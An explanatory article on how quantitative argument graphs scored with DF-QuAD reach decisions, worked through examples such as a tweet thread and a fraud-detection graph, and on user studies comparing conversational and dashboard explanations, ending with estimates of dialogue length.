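# Limits of conversational explanations for decisions made by large argument graphs

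## How an argument graph reaches a decision

An argument graph represents a decision as a set of reasons and the relations between them. Each reason is a point, and arrows show which reasons support a claim and which count against it. Each reason also has a number for how much weight it has on its own. A formula combines these into a single number for the claim being decided, and the system accepts the claim if that number is high enough. Researchers have used such graphs to separate rumours from news on social media, recommend films, flag fraud in online shopping and check factual claims. Computational argumentation, the branch of AI behind these graphs, is older than today's language models but now uses them heavily.

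Part of the appeal of an argument graph is that anyone can open it, read the arguments for and against the claim, and redo the arithmetic. Whether that amounts to an explanation depends on how the arithmetic works and where the graph came from.

### The parts of the graph

An *argument* is one reason or claim, such as "the delivery address is new". The calculation treats it as a single unit, and its wording has no effect once a person or program has drawn the links and set the weights.

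An argument's *base score* is its weight, from 0 to 1, before the other arguments are considered. An *attack* is a link that lowers the weight of the argument it points to, and a *support* is a link that raises it. An argument's *strength*, also from 0 to 1, is its weight after all attacks and supports are counted. The *strength rule* is the formula that calculates strengths from base scores and links. The *topic argument* is the one whose strength settles the decision. If there are several options, each can be a topic argument, and the strongest one wins.

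Researchers call a graph of this kind a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF, and a strength rule a "gradual semantics". *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) defines the graph as a finite set of arguments, the attacks and supports between them (no link can be both), and their base scores. The strength rule is separate from this definition, and there are several to choose from.

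*LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) interprets an argument's strength as its degree of acceptance, from 0 for total rejection to 1 for total acceptance. A strength of 0.6 is therefore not a probability, since the arithmetic does not ensure that claims with that strength are true 60% of the time.

### The DF-QuAD rule

The strength rule that appears most often in work on explanation is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". Rago, Toni and colleagues designed it in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates* to remove the sudden jumps in an earlier rule, QuAD. Under QuAD, an argument with very strong attackers and no supporter could have a strength of 0, and adding one very weak supporter could raise it to a comparatively high value.

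DF-QuAD works in two steps. It begins by combining all the attackers of an argument into one number. If their strengths are s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, then

attack total = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₙ)

The same formula combines the strengths of the supporters into a support total. An argument with no attackers has an attack total of 0, and one with no supporters has a support total of 0. One attacker of strength 0.5 gives a total of 0.5, two give 0.75 and three give 0.875, so each extra attacker of that strength adds less than the one before. A single attacker of strength 1 brings the total to 1, its maximum, so further attackers change nothing.

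(This is the textbook formula for the chance that at least one of several independent events happens. Reasons in a real dispute are often not independent. Two people who repeat the same point count as two attackers, unless whoever builds the graph merges them.)

The second step moves the base score by the difference between the totals:

- If the attack total is at least as large as the support total, strength = base score − base score × (attack total − support total).
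- If the support total is larger, strength = base score + (1 − base score) × (support total − attack total).

The score moves from its base towards 1 if the supporters have the higher total, and towards 0 if the attackers do. The difference between the totals is the fraction of that distance it covers. If the base score is 0.9, a difference of 0.2 in favour of the supporters adds a fifth of 0.1, giving 0.92, while the same difference in favour of the attackers subtracts a fifth of 0.9, giving 0.72. An argument keeps its base score if the totals are equal or if no other argument attacks or supports it.

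In the repaired version of QuAD, an argument with base score 0.5 and an attack total of 1 has strength 0. Adding one supporter of strength 0.01 raises its strength to 0.005, which is about as small an effect as such a weak supporter should have.

Each argument's strength depends on the strengths of the arguments that point to it, so the calculation has to start with the arguments that have no incoming links and work towards the topic argument. This requires a graph without loops. If A attacks B and B attacks A, neither strength can be calculated first, and the usual remedy is to update all the strengths repeatedly until they settle. This does not always happen, although Yin, Potyka and colleagues report that a continuous version of the update has fixed the problem in every known case.

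### Eight tweets about a siege

A small example shows the whole procedure. In *Gradual Argumentation Evaluation for Stance Aggregation in Automated Fake News Detection*, Kotonya and Toni (2019) proposed judging whether a tweet is a rumour by treating the replies as arguments for and against it. One of their threads is about the hostage-taking at the Lindt café in Sydney. In *Argument Attribution Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks (Technical Report)*, Yin, Potyka and Toni (2023) used the same thread, gave all eight tweets a base score of 0.5 and applied DF-QuAD. Tweet A is the topic argument.

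| Argument | Tweet | Link | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Up to 20 held hostage in Sydney Lindt Cafe siege" | (topic argument) | 0.59375 |
| B | "pretty sure it was" | supports A | 0.25 |
| C | "yeah terrible" | supports A | 0.5 |
| D | "all reports say 13" | attacks A | 0.4375 |
| E | "nonsense" | attacks B | 0.5 |
| F | "this number is ridiculous" | attacks D | 0.125 |
| G | "not convincing at all" | attacks F | 0.5 |
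| H | "you are an insensitive idiot!" | attacks F | 0.5 |

Nothing points to C, E, G or H, so they keep their base score of 0.5.

F has two attackers, G and H. Their attack total is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and F has no supporters, so its strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.125.

B has one attacker, E, with strength 0.5. Its strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

D has one attacker, F, but G and H have already reduced F's strength to 0.125. D's strength therefore falls only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.4375.

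The remaining argument, A, has two supporters, B and C, which give a support total of 1 − (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.625. Its only attacker, D, gives an attack total of 0.4375. The support total is larger by 0.1875, so A's final value is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1875 = 0.59375. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the system judges the tweet to be true.

H is an insult that gives no reason to doubt F, yet the graph records it as an attack and gives it as much weight as G. The links are also open to dispute. F, "this number is ridiculous", replies to someone who said 13, and a program could classify it as support for that person's complaint about the figure of 20. If F supported D, the same arithmetic would put A at 0.53125, which is still above the threshold, but only slightly.

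A's exact strength also depends on the choice of strength rule and base scores. Quadratic Energy, another common rule, subtracts the total strength of the attackers from that of the supporters. The net sum, z, moves the base score toward 1 if positive or toward 0 if negative, by a fraction z²/(1 + z²) of the remaining distance. On the same eight tweets, this rule gives A a strength of about 0.578. With DF-QuAD and base scores of 0.2 instead of 0.5 for the seven replies, A's strength is 0.5768. The verdict is the same each time, but explanations should not rely on the third decimal place, because it can change with these choices.

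The threshold is a bigger problem, because the verdict depends on where it is set. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) also uses DF-QuAD to check claims, but it allows three verdicts: false for strengths up to one third, true from two thirds, and uncertain in between. Under those thresholds, the café tweet would be uncertain, even though its graph and strength are the same.

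### Where the graphs come from

People built the early argument graphs by hand. Rago and colleagues give an example from design engineering, where the question is how to control the ventilation in a room. The options are a building management system and control by the users. Two arguments support the management system: it saves energy, and elderly occupants need simpler settings. Three arguments attack the second of these, including one that the building is meant for young professionals. With every base score at 0.5, the management system reaches 0.765625 and user control 0.5. These figures come from the older QuAD rule, but DF-QuAD gives the same ones on this graph. The people who made the decision wrote these reasons themselves, so they should recognise them.

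Building a graph by hand is impractical for a long debate, and much recent work therefore extracts the graph from text. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) does this for three European Parliament debates with 107 to 198 arguments each. A language model labels pairs of sentences as attack, support or neither. To test the labelling, people with expertise in EU politics labelled 481 pairs themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the human labels on 74% of them. Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers used to build the graphs because it was cheaper, matched on 68%.

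Roughly one label in three was wrong by the human standard. Newer models may well do better, but that standard is itself unreliable, since the human coders agreed with one another only 76.6% of the time. The base scores were no better justified. Cunningham and colleagues gave every speech argument 0.2 because that produced reasonable results in early trials, though they found other values made little difference to their conclusions.

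A language model can also write the reasons itself. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such system, ArgLLM. Given a claim, the model writes arguments for and against it and gives each a base score. DF-QuAD then uses these scores to compute the claim's strength, and the claim is judged true if its strength is above 0.5. For the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works, the model (Mixtral) wrote one supporting argument, scored at 0.85, and one attacking argument, scored at 0.70. The claim's strength was above the threshold, so it was judged true. The same model had answered "false" both when asked directly and when told to reason step by step.

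Given that divergence, using a graph could make decisions better or worse. In the original tests, ArgLLM did about as well as asking the model directly. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) tested it with a current model on six sets of debates, with questions such as which side won or whether a reply changed someone's mind. ArgLLM was right 65.69% of the time with one layer of arguments and 64.64% with two, compared with 74.38% for asking the model directly.

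Freedman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to assign base scores that lead to correct verdicts under DF-QuAD. Training raised accuracy on one set of 750 claims from 58.5% to 67.7%, slightly above the 65.9% of the best version that answered directly. On a second set of real-world claims, the best graph-based version reached 47.1%, compared with 48.5% for the best direct one. Using an explicit list of reasons can therefore reduce accuracy somewhat, and the size of the reduction depends a good deal on how the base scores are produced.

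### Graphs that stand in for another model

In every case so far where a system reaches a verdict, the graph is the decision procedure. DF-QuAD computes a score of 0.59375 from the eight tweets, and the system bases its verdict of "true" only on that score. Any correct statement about how the graph produced the score is therefore also correct about how the system decided.

In *Argumentative XAI*, Čyras, Rago and colleagues (2021) survey explanations built from argument graphs. They call a graph "intrinsic" if the system uses it to make decisions and "post-hoc" if it represents another model that makes them. A post-hoc graph may represent that model completely or only approximately. PageRank, the algorithm that ranks web pages by the links between them, can be translated completely, with pages and links as arguments and the PageRank calculation supplying their strengths. The graphs that researchers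 have drawn from Bayesian networks are approximate, since they show which variables bear on which but leave out much of the rest. Čyras, Rago and colleagues warn that the categories are not sharply separated and that some systems are hybrids.

*Interpreting Neural Networks as Gradual Argumentation Frameworks (Including Proof Appendix)* (2020) set out a formal link between neural networks and argument graphs. Each neuron becomes an argument, and its activation (its output for a given input) becomes the argument's strength. Connections with positive weight become supports, and those with negative weight become attacks. For an ordinary layered network the match can be exact, but the graph then has as many arguments as the network has neurons, which is too many for anyone to read. Merging neurons that behave alike before translating makes the graph smaller, but it then only approximates the network.

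Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, measured the gap between original and compressed networks trained to tell benign from malignant breast tumours. The output error is the squared difference between the two networks' outputs, and the internal error is the squared difference between each hidden neuron's activation and that of the group it was placed in. For a network with 20 hidden layers of 100 neurons, their method of compressing one layer at a time cut the output error from 0.0131 to 0.0104, about a fifth, and the internal error from 0.4342 to 0.4084, only about 6%. The two errors add up different things, so their sizes are not directly comparable. Still, the method reduced the output error by a much larger proportion than the internal error, which matters more for an explanation in terms of hidden arguments because such an explanation describes the inside of the network.

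A compressed graph can hide reasons against a decision even when its error is low. Suppose two hidden neurons always have the same activation, and one pushes towards "malignant" with weight 0.8 while the other pushes against it with weight 0.7. Kim and Lee's method adds up the outgoing weights of merged neurons, so the pair becomes one argument with a support of 0.1. The output does not change, and both error measures stay at zero. But a doctor who asks what in the network counted against the diagnosis, and gets the answer from the compressed graph, will not learn about the second neuron.

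*Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers (2025)* trains two agents to argue over the features that an image classifier has learned. One of its tests of faithfulness counts how often the verdict drawn from the exchange matches the correct label for the image. This is indirect evidence at best, because the exchange and the classifier can both be right for different reasons, and they can disagree on the very images that someone wants explained.

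Graphs written by language models fall somewhere in between. Freedman and colleagues describe their 2026 verdicts as "faithful, by construction" to the arguments and scores behind them. This is correct, and it is an advantage over a model's written-out reasoning, which may have nothing to do with its answer. But the guarantee covers only the step from the graph to the verdict. How the model came to write those arguments and not others, or to score one at 0.85, is as opaque as anything else a language model does.

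The scores also change with wording. When Freedman and colleagues reworded arguments without changing their meaning, the untrained model's base scores had a variance of 0.013, a typical swing of about a tenth of the whole scale. Training reduced the variance to 0.005.

The method that Han and colleagues propose in place of ArgLLM has another such gap. It reached 78.41% accuracy on the debates, better than any of the direct approaches. But it replaces the topic argument's neutral base score of 0.5 with the score a model gives the answer when asked directly, before it considers any arguments. Accuracy fell when the researchers restored the neutral value. Part of the decision therefore depends on a number given without reasons, and an explanation based only on the arguments omits that part.

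### What there is to tell

Suppose, though, that the graph really is the decision procedure and its links and base scores are beyond dispute. Someone whose tweet it judged, or whose payment it blocked, asks why. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) sorts explanations by the question they answer: what led to this outcome, why the system did not reach a different one (and what would have happened with different information), or how to change the system to get a better result.

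For the eight tweets, we could show the entire calculation in a few lines. Few people would sit through the full calculation for a fraud-detection graph of 48 arguments. We could instead follow the links in conversation, by saying that A stands because B and C support it, and that although D attacks A, F attacks D. We could also give each tweet an attribution score, a number for how much it raised or lowered the strength of A. The conversation and the scores both draw on the same arithmetic as the full calculation, but each leaves some of it out. What can we tell someone who asks "why?" about such a calculation that is true, answers the question they meant, and is short enough to follow?

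## Deciding whether a conversation suits the question

Question-and-answer explanations are older than argument graphs. In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system that applied several hundred if-then rules to diagnose bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. MYCIN asked the doctor questions to collect facts, and the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. It then displayed the rule it was trying to apply, and typing WHY again showed the goal that the rule served. The command HOW worked in the opposite direction, showing the rules that had produced a conclusion.

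A doctor using MYCIN could check the step that looked doubtful and skip the rest. But the program's commands could only display rules, and some rules came without a reason. One rule excluded tetracycline for children under eight because the drug stains developing teeth, but William Clancey, who adapted MYCIN for teaching, pointed out that the program didn't record this reason. Argument graphs have the same limit. Anyone who follows the links far enough reaches an argument that no other argument points to, and can learn only that a person or a model gave it a base score, such as 0.5.

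### Why people explain things in conversation

*Modeling the Quality of Dialogical Explanations* (Alshomary, Lange and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that most explanations take place in dialogue. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys more than 250 social-science publications on how people explain things to each other, and most of the findings favour conversation.

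People who ask "why?" usually have a contrast in mind. A customer whose payment the system blocked may be wondering why last week's payment from the same card went through. The word "why" doesn't reveal the contrast, but a follow-up question often will. Computing the answer to a contrastive question is a separate problem. People also rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They want one or two causes, and an explanation that takes account of what they already know. A printout of 48 arguments gives them too many reasons and ignores what they know. A conversation can begin with one reason and go further only where the listener is lost or unconvinced.

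The philosopher Douglas Walton defined explanation as an exchange in which one party transfers understanding to another. It succeeds only if the person who asked can show that they now understand, and the explainer may have to question them to find out. Walton also distinguished explanation from argument, which people ask for when they doubt a claim. People who ask for an explanation accept that something happened and want to make sense of it.

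The customer with the blocked payment usually accepts that the system blocked it but doubts that it should have. An argument graph suits this case because the reasons that produced the decision are the ones the customer may want to dispute. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proposes a framework in which a person and an AI agent trade arguments to resolve differences in their knowledge.

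Miller's survey reports that "Probabilities probably don't matter", meaning that people find causes more satisfying than statistics. This seems to count against using numbers at all. If a shop tells a customer that 80% of similar orders are fraudulent, the customer still does not know what is wrong with those orders.

Miller's finding is a good reason to begin with the arguments and leave a figure like 0.59375 for later. It is a much weaker reason to avoid attribution scores, which are a different kind of number from the ones the finding concerns. For example, "The new address raised the fraud score by 0.2" describes what one cause did in this decision, without using statistics about other orders.

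### Reading a dialogue off the graph

A simple program can turn an argument graph into a dialogue. It can start at the topic argument, name the strongest supporter and mention the strongest attacker in an "although" clause. If the user asks about either of them, the program moves to that argument and does the same again. It stops at arguments with no incoming links, where it can only quote the text that the argument came from. A few sentence templates are enough to produce these replies, so the program doesn't need a language model to word them.

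In *Extracting dialogical explanations for review aggregations with argumentative dialogical agents*, Cocarascu, Rago and Toni (2019) built an agent of this type for films. Rotten Tomatoes scores each film by the percentage of critics who reviewed it positively, which leaves out what they liked or disliked. The agent extracts an argument graph from the reviews, computes the film's strength and answers questions about it. The strengths it computed were comparable with the Rotten Tomatoes scores.

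Suppose the reviews of Steven Spielberg's film *The Post* yield two supporters, good acting (strength 0.8) and good directing (0.6), and one attacker, weak writing (0.7). The program would reply that critics rated the film highly because the acting was good, although the writing was weak. If the user asked what was good about the acting, the program would go down one link and might name Meryl Streep. A further question would bring up a line from a review. The user reaches the evidence in three short replies without having to read about the directing.

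The reply leaves out how much each argument weighs. With a base score of 0.5 and DF-QuAD, this film has a strength of 0.61. If the complaint about the writing had a strength of only 0.1, the film's strength would be 0.91, and the program could give the same reply. A reader told "Although the writing was weak" can't tell whether that objection almost outweighed the film's merits or hardly mattered.

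The eight tweets about the café siege show a benefit and a danger of this procedure. The program would reply that the original tweet stands because someone answered "yeah terrible", although another person wrote "all reports say 13". Any reader can see that "yeah terrible" is no evidence about the number of hostages. One sentence of conversation has exposed a bad link that a table of strengths might not have revealed.

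Suppose the user asks what answers the objection about 13 hostages. The program follows the link and quotes the reply, "this number is ridiculous". The objection keeps seven eighths of its strength, but the quote makes it sound refuted.

A counterattack is a complete answer to an objection in an older kind of argument graph, where attacks have no weights and each argument is either accepted or rejected. Čyras and colleagues show how to obtain a dialogue from such a graph using a dispute tree. A proponent puts forward the topic argument, an opponent attacks it, and the proponent counterattacks, until one side has no reply left. If the proponent makes the last move on every branch, the topic argument is accepted and the opponent's attacks fail. In a weighted graph, making the last move proves much less, because a successful counterattack may leave the objection with most of its strength.

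### Chat against dashboard

Researchers have mostly tested conversational explanations on machine-learning models, whose inputs are features such as income or age, and seldom on argument graphs. *Argumentative Explanations for Recommendations Based on Reviews*, a dissertation on a system closer to the film agent, reports that letting people question a recommender system can improve how they rate its explanations, transparency and trustworthiness. These ratings are opinions, and people can like an explanation without understanding it, so trials that test participants on questions with right answers are more informative.

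In an early study, *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022), conversation did much better than a popular point-and-click dashboard. The chat system, TalkToModel, uses a language model to translate each question into a command such as "rank the features" or "change this value", then runs the command and puts the result into a template. The participants, 45 health workers and 13 machine-learning professionals, answered questions about a model that predicts diabetes. Each answered five questions with the chat and five similar ones with the dashboard, and could mark a question as impossible to determine.

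Of the questions they answered, health workers got 91.8% right with the chat and 66.1% with the dashboard, while the professionals got 100% and 62.5%. Health workers also gave up less often with the chat. If unanswered questions count as wrong, they scored about 79% with the chat and 49% with the dashboard. The median time per question fell from 159 seconds with the dashboard to 76 with the chat.

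This trial mostly measured how easily people could look things up. Health workers made almost half of their dashboard mistakes on two questions about the most important features for a single patient. To answer these on the dashboard, they had to find the right tab, select the patient and sort the features, whereas in the chat they could just ask. The chat could answer because it had computed the importance of each feature. One sample reply, for example, gives body mass index an average rank of 2.86 among eight features for a group of patients. TalkToModel is therefore good evidence that people like to get numbers by asking for them, but it provides no evidence that a dialogue without numbers can replace them.

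In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) tested how well people could predict, once the explanations were gone, whether a model would put a person's income above or below $50,000. Between an initial and a final test, one group read a report containing all the explanations, while the other picked questions from a list and saw the answers in a chat window. The group that picked questions did better on the final test (p = 0.004) but rated its own understanding no higher.

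The researchers analysed data from 107 of the 200 people they recruited. They excluded people who rushed, failed attention checks or justified their answers with an irrelevant feature the researchers had planted. The result therefore may not hold for real customers who aren't paying attention.

A newer trial found no advantage for a chatbot over fixed written explanations. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, asked 42 people to forecast bike rentals with the help of a deliberately flawed model. Everyone saw plots of how each feature affected the forecast. Some could also question a chatbot built on a language model, while the others had a fixed set of written questions and answers. After the help was taken away, the chatbot group answered 50% of the questions about the model correctly and the other group 47%. On questions about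 where the model went wrong, the scores were 34% and 31%. The chatbot group's own forecasts were very slightly worse, and none of these differences was significant.

Kruschel and colleagues are too confident in expecting that a larger sample would not change the result much. With roughly 21 people in each group, their study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the chatbot. Many participants also made little use of the help they had.

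All three trials may show that people benefit from choosing their own questions, and that free conversation adds little beyond that. Mindlin's comparison group could not choose. Kruschel's could, by opening the entries they wanted, and in that trial the advantage of conversation disappeared. TalkToModel's dashboard also offered a choice, but choosing took a lot of work. If this reading is right, a list of sensible questions next to the decision might serve a fraud team nearly as well as a chatbot, and the list is easier to check.

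### People agree more, even when the system is wrong

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the largest of the comparisons between chat and dashboard, which also measured what people did with bad advice. In it, 306 people judged ten loan applications, each described by eleven features. They first decided alone, then could change their decisions after seeing advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time.

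One group received the advice without explanations. The other four groups could consult the same five kinds of explanation, one group through a dashboard and the others through three different chats. The plain chat offered questions from a menu. A variant also gave people feedback on the features they had used in their first decision, to make them think harder. The last chat ran on GPT-4 and accepted any typed question.

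| Interface | Minutes spent | Final decisions correct | Took advice that corrected their mistake | Kept a correct decision against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 22 | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Menu chat | 52 | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Menu chat with feedback | 45 | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| Language-model chat | 62 | 63% | 48% | 11% |

People who had been right at first, and then saw wrong advice, kept their decision 57% of the time without explanations. With the language model they did so 11% of the time, significantly less than with the dashboard. The menu chats were not significantly worse than the dashboard, so the trial does not show that conversation as such makes people more gullible. Every kind of explanation did, and the most fluent one did it most. (With the advice wrong on about three loans in ten, each person's score rests on very few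 cases. The averages over 61 or 62 people are steadier.)

Overall accuracy hardly changed. The menu chat helped people accept corrections but also made them less resistant to errors, and it took more than twice as long as no explanation.

The differences in understanding and trust between the conversational interface and the dashboard were slight and not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract reports that the conversational interface improved both. The language-model group did significantly worse on the one objective measure of understanding. That result calls for some caution because the measure compared the three features that people named as most important to *their own* decision with the model's ranking, and someone could know exactly what drove the model and still disagree with it.

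He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people who have seen an explanation overestimate how well they understand the system. This fits the results, although the trial did not test it directly. A simpler possibility is that explanations add reasons supporting the advice, and people defer to them. The menu chat with feedback was meant to counteract uncritical agreement but did not.

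*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a milder version of the pattern with written explanations, which made good advice more persuasive but did not help people spot bad advice. The explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, 40.0% overrode it without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference well within chance.

A dialogue that opens with the strongest reason for a decision could well have the same effect, and an "although" clause may not offset it. That is a serious drawback for a fraud analyst who can release a payment. The customer cannot overrule the system, but may give up a justified complaint because the explanation sounded reasonable. Anyone who uses a dialogue for either purpose should test it on wrong decisions as well as right ones, and count how many of the wrong ones people catch.

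### Answers that people read into an explanation

A dialogue can also mislead someone about a question it never addressed. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Participants saw one explanation at a time and answered questions about it, including some that the explanation could not settle.

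One explanation was a set of curves, each showing how the score would change if a single feature changed. The curves do not show how important each feature is to the current score, but all nine participants used them to rank the features, for instance by assuming that the feature with the steepest curve mattered most. Seven also inferred a ranking from a list of the smallest changes that would raise the score.

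People who had inferred the wrong ranking did not reliably correct it when they were also given the right explanation. Some used the explanation to confirm the ranking they had already inferred, while others ignored it. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably fix this either, because it never told people why their first inference was wrong.

Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot that checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it cannot, the chatbot tells the user why and provides another explanation that can. In a trial, 316 participants practised on two applicants and then answered ten questions about two new ones without the chatbot. The right answer to six of the questions was "Cannot tell from this explanation".

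People who had seen only the curves recognised 16.4% of those six questions as unanswerable. A chatbot that only stated the limits of the explanation raised this to 34.3%, and the full version raised it to 60.6%. For people who had seen importance scores instead of curves, the figures were 28.7%, 49.7% and 65.7%. This group's accuracy on the questions that the scores could answer also rose, from 67.6% to 80.4%, so they had not simply learned to click "cannot tell". People using the full chatbot still failed to recognise more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

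Nobody in this trial saw an argument graph, but people would probably treat a dialogue the same way. A dialogue gives one reason immediately and others only on request, which looks much like a ranking. People are also likely to want a ranking. Of the questions participants typed, 77.5% went beyond the explanation they were shown, and among participants who saw the curves, the most common request of this kind was for a ranking of the features.

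### A test for the question

Methnani, Dignum and Theodorou (2023), in *Clash of the Explainers*, argue that no single method of explanation suits every person and purpose, and that a system should choose one to fit the case. For argument graphs, much of that choice depends on the question. A simple test is whether the answer could change if the graph kept the same arguments and links but had different weights. If it could, the links alone cannot supply the answer.

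Here are some questions that the customer with the blocked payment might ask:

| Question | Do the links answer it? | What the answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the new delivery address count against me? | Yes | The link from that argument |
| I have been a customer for years. What speaks against that? | Yes | The attackers of that argument |
| Did those attackers settle the matter? | No | The argument's strength before and after the attacks |
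| Which reason mattered most? | No | An attribution score for each reason |
| How close was I to having the payment approved? | No | The strength of the topic argument and the threshold |

Intuition is most likely to go wrong on the question of which reason mattered most. Suppose the topic argument "this payment is fraudulent" has a base score of 0.5. Two arguments support it, a new address with strength 0.8 and an unusually large order with strength 0.2. The customer's long history attacks it with strength 0.3. DF-QuAD gives the topic argument a strength of 0.77. If the two supporters swap strengths, the links and the result stay the same, but the large order now matters more than the address.

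A program that always begins with the strongest supporter would mention the address in one case and the order in the other. This helps a listener who knows the rule, but it doesn't show whether the second-strongest supporter was nearly as strong or negligible. In a graph with dozens of arguments, most of the reasons will never come up.

A conversation suits a bare "why?", because a true and relevant reason is an acceptable answer. It can continue as long as the follow-up questions are about which arguments support or attack which others. When the customer asks "how much?" or "which matters most?", the experience of Xuan and colleagues suggests telling them that the reasons given so far do not settle this, and then giving the figure that does. The system can give that figure in the chat, as TalkToModel did, provided that the figure comes from a calculation.

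## Estimating how long the dialogue will be

In the film example, three short replies were enough to reach the evidence, but a fraud decision may rest on dozens of arguments. Before writing any dialogue, the person explaining the decision can work out from the graph how many questions and how much reading a full explanation would take. Both depend on the size of the graph, but much more on how many arguments share the same premises.

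### Counting the turns on a fraud graph

*Explaining Arguments' Strength* (Yin, Potyka and Toni, 2024) lists every argument and link in a graph that Chi and colleagues designed in 2021 to detect fraud in online shopping. The graph has one topic argument, "It is a fraud case", and 47 others that bear on it. Of the 47 links, 43 are supports and 4 are attacks. Each of the 47 arguments points to exactly one other, so the graph is a tree with the topic argument at the top.

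Seven of the 47 belong to a branch that denies fraud, mostly on the grounds that the suspect was not fully responsible (under age, for example, or negligent). The other 40 belong to a branch about the legal elements of fraud. Those near the top are general claims about the suspect's behaviour and intention, and those at the bottom are details that a payment company could check, such as whether the account that received the money "has a high-risk record". The longest chains from a detail to the topic argument have six links.

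Suppose the program answers each "why?" with all the reasons that point directly to the argument the user asked about. Twenty-one arguments, including the topic, have such reasons, so a user who wants the full explanation asks 21 questions and reads 21 answers, for a total of 42 turns.

The 47 statements contain 289 words. We allow one linking word per statement, such as "because" or "although", and ten words per question, since the user has to name the argument they are asking about. The total is about 550 words, or a little over two minutes of reading at 240 words a minute.

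This assumes the user knows that the other 27 arguments have no reasons beneath them. A user who asks about those too will be told each time that there is no further reason. These extra exchanges, at 15 words each, lengthen the dialogue to 96 turns and about 950 words.

A program could also give one reason at a time. *Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation* (Ho and Schlobach, 2025) includes a sample dialogue about whether a man named Victor is a researcher. Its four turns are 21 to 29 words long because each restates the claim before giving the reason. At 25 words per answer and five per question, 47 exchanges come to about 1,400 words.

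| How the dialogue runs | Turns | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All direct reasons in one answer | 42 | 550 | 2 minutes |
| The same, but the user asks about every argument | 96 | 950 | 4 minutes |
| One reason per answer | 94 | 1,400 | 6 minutes |

The reading times leave out typing and thinking, which probably take longer than reading. In the loan trial by He and colleagues, each application took three minutes longer with the menu chat than with advice alone, even though the model had only eleven features.

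However, few users will ask everything. *Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection [Technical Report]* (2025) points out that a system can present a debate from an argument graph all at once or step by step as the user responds. The counts above give the length of the all-at-once version. A user who follows a single chain to the bottom of the fraud graph asks at most six questions and sees at most 14 of the 47 arguments, which may not be the right ones.

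Reading the statements before generating anything is also useful. The argument that directly supports "It is a fraud case" has the same wording, and the one that attacks it is "It is not a fraud case". The first answer would therefore be "It is a fraud case because it is a fraud case, although it is not a fraud case".

### Why shared premises are worse

A tree is the easy case because each argument has only one place in the dialogue. Suppose instead that "this payment is fraudulent" has two supporters, "the delivery address is suspicious" and "the phone number is suspicious". "The customer has just moved abroad" attacks both of them. "The bank has no record of a move" attacks that in turn. (Yin and colleagues use a graph of this shape as their running example.)

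Four arguments lie below the topic. A program that follows each line of reasoning separately will explain the address, then the move, then the bank record. It will then explain the phone number, and go through the move and the bank record again. That makes six dialogue moves for four arguments. The program has in effect unfolded the graph into a tree, with a separate copy of a shared argument for every route from it to the topic.

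We can count the copies without drawing the tree. The topic argument counts as 1, and we work downwards from there. The count for any other argument is the sum of the counts for the arguments it points to. Here the address and the phone number each count as 1, the move counts as 1 + 1 = 2, and the bank record also counts as 2. The total, excluding the topic, is six.

Small overlaps like this do little harm, but their effect multiplies across layers. For example, 20 arguments could be arranged in four layers of five. The five in the top layer point to the topic, and every argument in a lower layer points to all five in the layer above.

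| Layer | Arguments | Copies of each | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (top) | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| 4 | 5 | 125 | 625 |
| Total | 20 | | 780 |

At 25 words a move, the dialogue would be 19,500 words long and take more than 80 minutes to read. A fifth layer would add five arguments and 3,125 moves. The graph has fewer than half as many arguments as the fraud graph, so the number of arguments alone does not predict length well.

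People who build graphs by hand are unlikely to link everything to everything, but graphs translated from ordinary layered neural networks have this shape because each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. The network that Kim and Lee compressed, with 20 hidden layers of 100 neurons each, would unfold into more than 10⁴⁰ moves.

### When a dialogue can refer back

Almost all of this repetition is unnecessary. An argument has a single strength under DF-QuAD, and the reasons for that strength are the same whichever route the user took to reach the argument. Once the program has explained why the claim that the customer moved abroad is weak, its explanation of the phone number can simply be "the same doubt about the move applies here".

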